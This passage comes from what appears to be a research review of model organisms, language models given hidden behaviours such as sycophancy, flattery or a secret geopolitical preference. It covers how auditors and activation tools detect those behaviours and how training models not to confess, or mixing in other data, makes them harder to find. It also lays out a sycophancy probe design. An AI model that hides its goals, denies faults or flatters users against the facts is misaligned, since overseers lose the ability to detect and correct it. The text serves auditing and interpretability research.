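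The same vectors can be used for steering. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers added its difference vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An investigator agent that had access to these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad training objective for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations.

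Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by always representing cakes. To test this, they replaced the component of the organism's activations along the difference vector with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them. Fine-tuning had in effect built a steering vector into these organisms, so a method that looks for average differences will find it for much the same reason that a probe finds a planted vector. However, they found few or no readable traces of ordinary chat training.

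One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, none of their agents could reliably identify even the broad objective, but mixing also weakened the false beliefs that training was meant to instill, most clearly in a small Llama model. Later results are less encouraging. Across eight comparisons in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixing made the quirk harder for activation oracles to identify in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made an organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The organisms had picked up formatting from the chat data, such as bullet points, so mixing can leave a new mark even when it removes another.

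### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these testbeds by model size. It contains 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B with hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents describing a fictional AI, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. Many of these models readily confessed, so the researchers trained each of them not to, again in two ways. The milder method only shows the model good answers, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalises confessions.

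An investigator agent then questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations with KTO, the stronger training against confession.

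Whether tools that use activations helped the agent also depended on how the target model had been trained. On the easiest group, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models given the milder training on demonstrations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO. The best tool overall, at 58.0%, had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, and didn't use activations. A developer would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about an activation tool by testing it only on the easiest group or only on the KTO-trained models.

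A tool may also perform poorly because the version tested was a poor one. Steering the target toward honesty reduced the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. Herbster and colleagues later gave their agent a different honesty vector and steering method. On the document-trained models, it found the hidden behaviour in 83–91% of cases, compared with 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% with no steering. They did not report results for the demonstration-trained models, which are harder to audit.

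Some document-trained models can be recognized from their answers alone. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026) examined the smaller Qwen versions of AuditBench and found that 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, the flattery model credited PRISM-4's communication style. Arcadia Alignment also found that most model organisms, from several suites, had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. A model that no longer has consistent preferences is a poor stand-in for one with a value when testing value detectors. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the Qwen models' training format probably explains their broken reasoning, and that the main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter found the preference result interesting but most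 of the other evidence weak.

AuditBench's models also differ in how often they show their behaviour, so a model might be easy to audit because it misbehaves more. *The Model Organism Lottery* controls for this in 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, with harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the seven training techniques use demonstrations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh adds examples of the quirk to OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how a trait might arise in practice. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the model from the seventh technique.

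They then tried activation oracles, steering, and two methods for finding which words an activation promotes. Results still varied widely between techniques, and the techniques' ranking changed from quirk to quirk. The most consistent pattern was that quirks from the integrated preference training were among the hardest to identify.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to identify. Each student was a clean model trained on answers written by an organism from the other model family. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. For students of preference-trained organisms, the rate was 5.6%. A possible reason is that directly trained organisms retain traces of their stylistically odd training data, while students are exposed to the quirk only through their teacher's ordinary writing.

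The same may be true of steered models. If models that behave alike can differ this much in how readable they are, a steered model can behave like a trained one without being an equally hard test. It is probably one of the easier tests for any method that averages activations over many texts, because averaging removes most of the variation between texts and leaves the steering vector.

### Would a steered model pass as a good organism?

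Wang and colleagues propose that an organism should show the target behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce natural text and activations. They measure the behaviour on prompts that should trigger it and on matched prompts that should not. For abilities, they compare the organism with the original model on MMLU and on a judge's rating of chat answers.

To measure how natural the reasoning is, they show a judge maths solutions from both models and ask which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. Guessing gives 1, and being right 75% of the time gives 0.5. For activations, they repeat Minder and colleagues' test on web text and subtract from 1 the fraction of words related to the training objective.

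Some existing model organisms do not do well on tests of chat quality and reasoning. Wang and colleagues retested 80 models from the Pando suite that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and they scored 46.7% on reasoning. Training on preference pairs instead of demonstrations significantly improved both.

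These scores also predict how well interpretability tools work, but not always in the same direction. Among 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that reads words off activations found more signs of the quirk in models with higher MMLU scores (a rank correlation of 0.76), so damage to an organism can make its quirk harder to detect. In a new suite of models with biases in medical reasoning, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about a planted racial bias (0.49), but those with better chat quality revealed less about a planted gender bias (−0.40).

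Wang and colleagues did not score steered models, so how one would do is a matter of inference. A moderate flattery vector would probably pass on behaviour, since flattery needs no trigger. A quirk that should appear only in military contexts would probably fail, because an ordinary steering vector acts on every prompt. (The optimized backdoor vector described earlier is an exception.)

General abilities would probably survive moderate steering but not strong steering. When Wang and colleagues steered models toward honesty to audit them, answers were often incoherent once the steering vector was longer than the median activation at the steered layer. Whether the reasoning would look natural depends on the trait. A judge could easily spot a model that calls every maths problem wonderful, but might not notice one with an unusual opinion about zoning laws.

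A high score on the activation test would not show that a steered model is realistic, because the score depends on where and when the experimenter steers. If the experimenter adds αv to every token at the middle layer, the average difference there on web text is exactly αv. The words this vector promotes would presumably relate to flattery, so the model would fail. If the experimenter instead steers at a later layer, or only while the model is writing its reply, the middle-layer difference on web text is exactly zero and the model gets a perfect score, even though the trait is just as artificial.

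### A worked design for sycophancy

Suppose researchers want to know what a linear probe for sycophancy can detect. They should first decide which kind of sycophancy they mean. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for agreeing with users' factual errors and for agreeing with their opinions. Each probe scored above 0.90 on the kind it was trained to detect, but scores on the other kind were lower by 0.06–0.07 in a Gemma model and by 0.22–0.30 in a Llama model. If the researchers planted one kind and tested for the other, they could wrongly conclude that the probe was bad. In this example, the trait is agreeing with a user's factual claim that the model can otherwise identify as false.

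One group then plants the trait and another builds the detector, and the two share only that definition. The planting group might compute its vector from open-ended answers given under opposite system prompts. The detector group could use data like Bajwa and Poesio's, in which a professor states a belief and asks the assistant what it thinks. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the assistant honestly agrees, so a probe that has only learned to recognise agreement misclassifies these as sycophantic.

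The detector group should fix the probe's weights, layer and threshold on the unsteered model before anyone runs it on a steered one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* follows this order, fitting every method on the original model before applying it to the organism. Once both directions are final, the researchers publish their dot product. In the grades of overlap described earlier, the plant and the detector share only the trait's name. If the probe passes, the researchers can claim that two independently built directions have something in common, which may be sycophancy or a side effect such as warmth.

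Next, the planting group prepares the model at several steering strengths, including zero. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered three models at −3, 0 and 3 and had a judge score each answer for sycophancy and coherence. Three settings are enough to show that a vector works, but finding the weakest trait that the probe detects requires more settings, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The results support a claim about the probe's detection limit for this vector, much as the implant ladder did for SteerCheck. A detection at zero may reflect sycophancy that the model already had.

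The planting group also makes decoys by the same method, such as vectors for cheerfulness, long answers and general agreement, and adds some random directions. It matches the effect of each on neutral text to that of the sycophancy vector, as Luo and colleagues did with their comparison vectors. The detector group receives the models labelled only with code numbers. If the probe responds clearly more to planted sycophancy than to any decoy, the researchers can claim the probe is specific to sycophancy relative to those decoys.

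The answer key should come from what the models write. A third group, which hasn't seen the contrast sets, asks each question in three versions: the user is wrong, the user is right, or the user gives no opinion. It uses only facts that the unsteered model gets right when the user gives no opinion. A sycophancy vector should add errors mainly when the user is wrong. If the model also makes more mistakes when the user gives no opinion, the vector may have made it less accurate rather than more likely to agree. The group checks its judge model against human raters, then records a result such as "agrees with 45% of false claims, up from 10%". This result describes the model's behaviour and doesn't show that the model values pleasing people.

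Scoring each answer also makes it possible to compare sycophantic and honest answers from the same steered model, which avoids much of the circularity. At a given strength, every answer's activations include the same added vector, but only some answers are sycophantic. Suppose the vector raises all the probe's scores by 3, sycophantic answers score 1 point higher than honest ones even without steering, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing sycophantic answers from the steered model with honest answers from the unsteered one gives an AUROC of 0.998. Comparing the two kinds of answer within the steered model gives 0.76, because the 3 points cancel out. The lower figure is a much better estimate of how well the probe detects sycophancy.

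The final test uses models trained to have the same trait. They should come from several training recipes, for example demonstrations, preference pairs and distillation, because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that results on one recipe may not carry over to another. Each model needs a matched control like those in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), where one model learned to endorse flawed arguments and its control was trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers. Comparing each model with its control makes it less likely that the probe succeeds by detecting fine-tuning in general.

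The researchers should also match the trained and steered models for how often they agree with false claims. They can adjust the trained model's rate by blending its weights with the original model's, but they have to measure the rate that results. In one of the medical organisms that Wang and colleagues blended, the bias was as frequent with 80% of the trained weight change as with all of it, but with 60% or less it was too weak to count as installed.

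The testbed should include at least one model that became sycophantic without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model needed at least 75,000 examples from an ordinary preference dataset to become as sycophantic as the fully trained version. Removing more than 70% of the data made no difference. Because the cause is spread across so many examples, there is no narrow training topic to leave an obvious mark. Such a model also lacks a clean control. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that the examples used before preference training were about as sycophantic as the preference data, so an earlier version of the model may already have the trait. The researchers would again have to compare sycophantic and honest answers from the same model.

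Researchers should report both a probe's AUROC and its accuracy at the original threshold. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a probe trained on users' incorrect suggestions still ranked answers well when users applied a different kind of pressure, such as wanting a particular answer, but its accuracy at the original threshold fell to chance. Such a probe could be useful for comparing answers but not for flagging individual answers.

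If the probe finds the planted trait but misses an equally frequent trained one, the probe's detection limit applies only to the steered model. If it finds the trained trait but misses the planted one, the problem is probably the vector, and the trained result should count for more. If it finds both, the researchers can claim that the probe detects agreement with false claims in models trained by the methods they tried.
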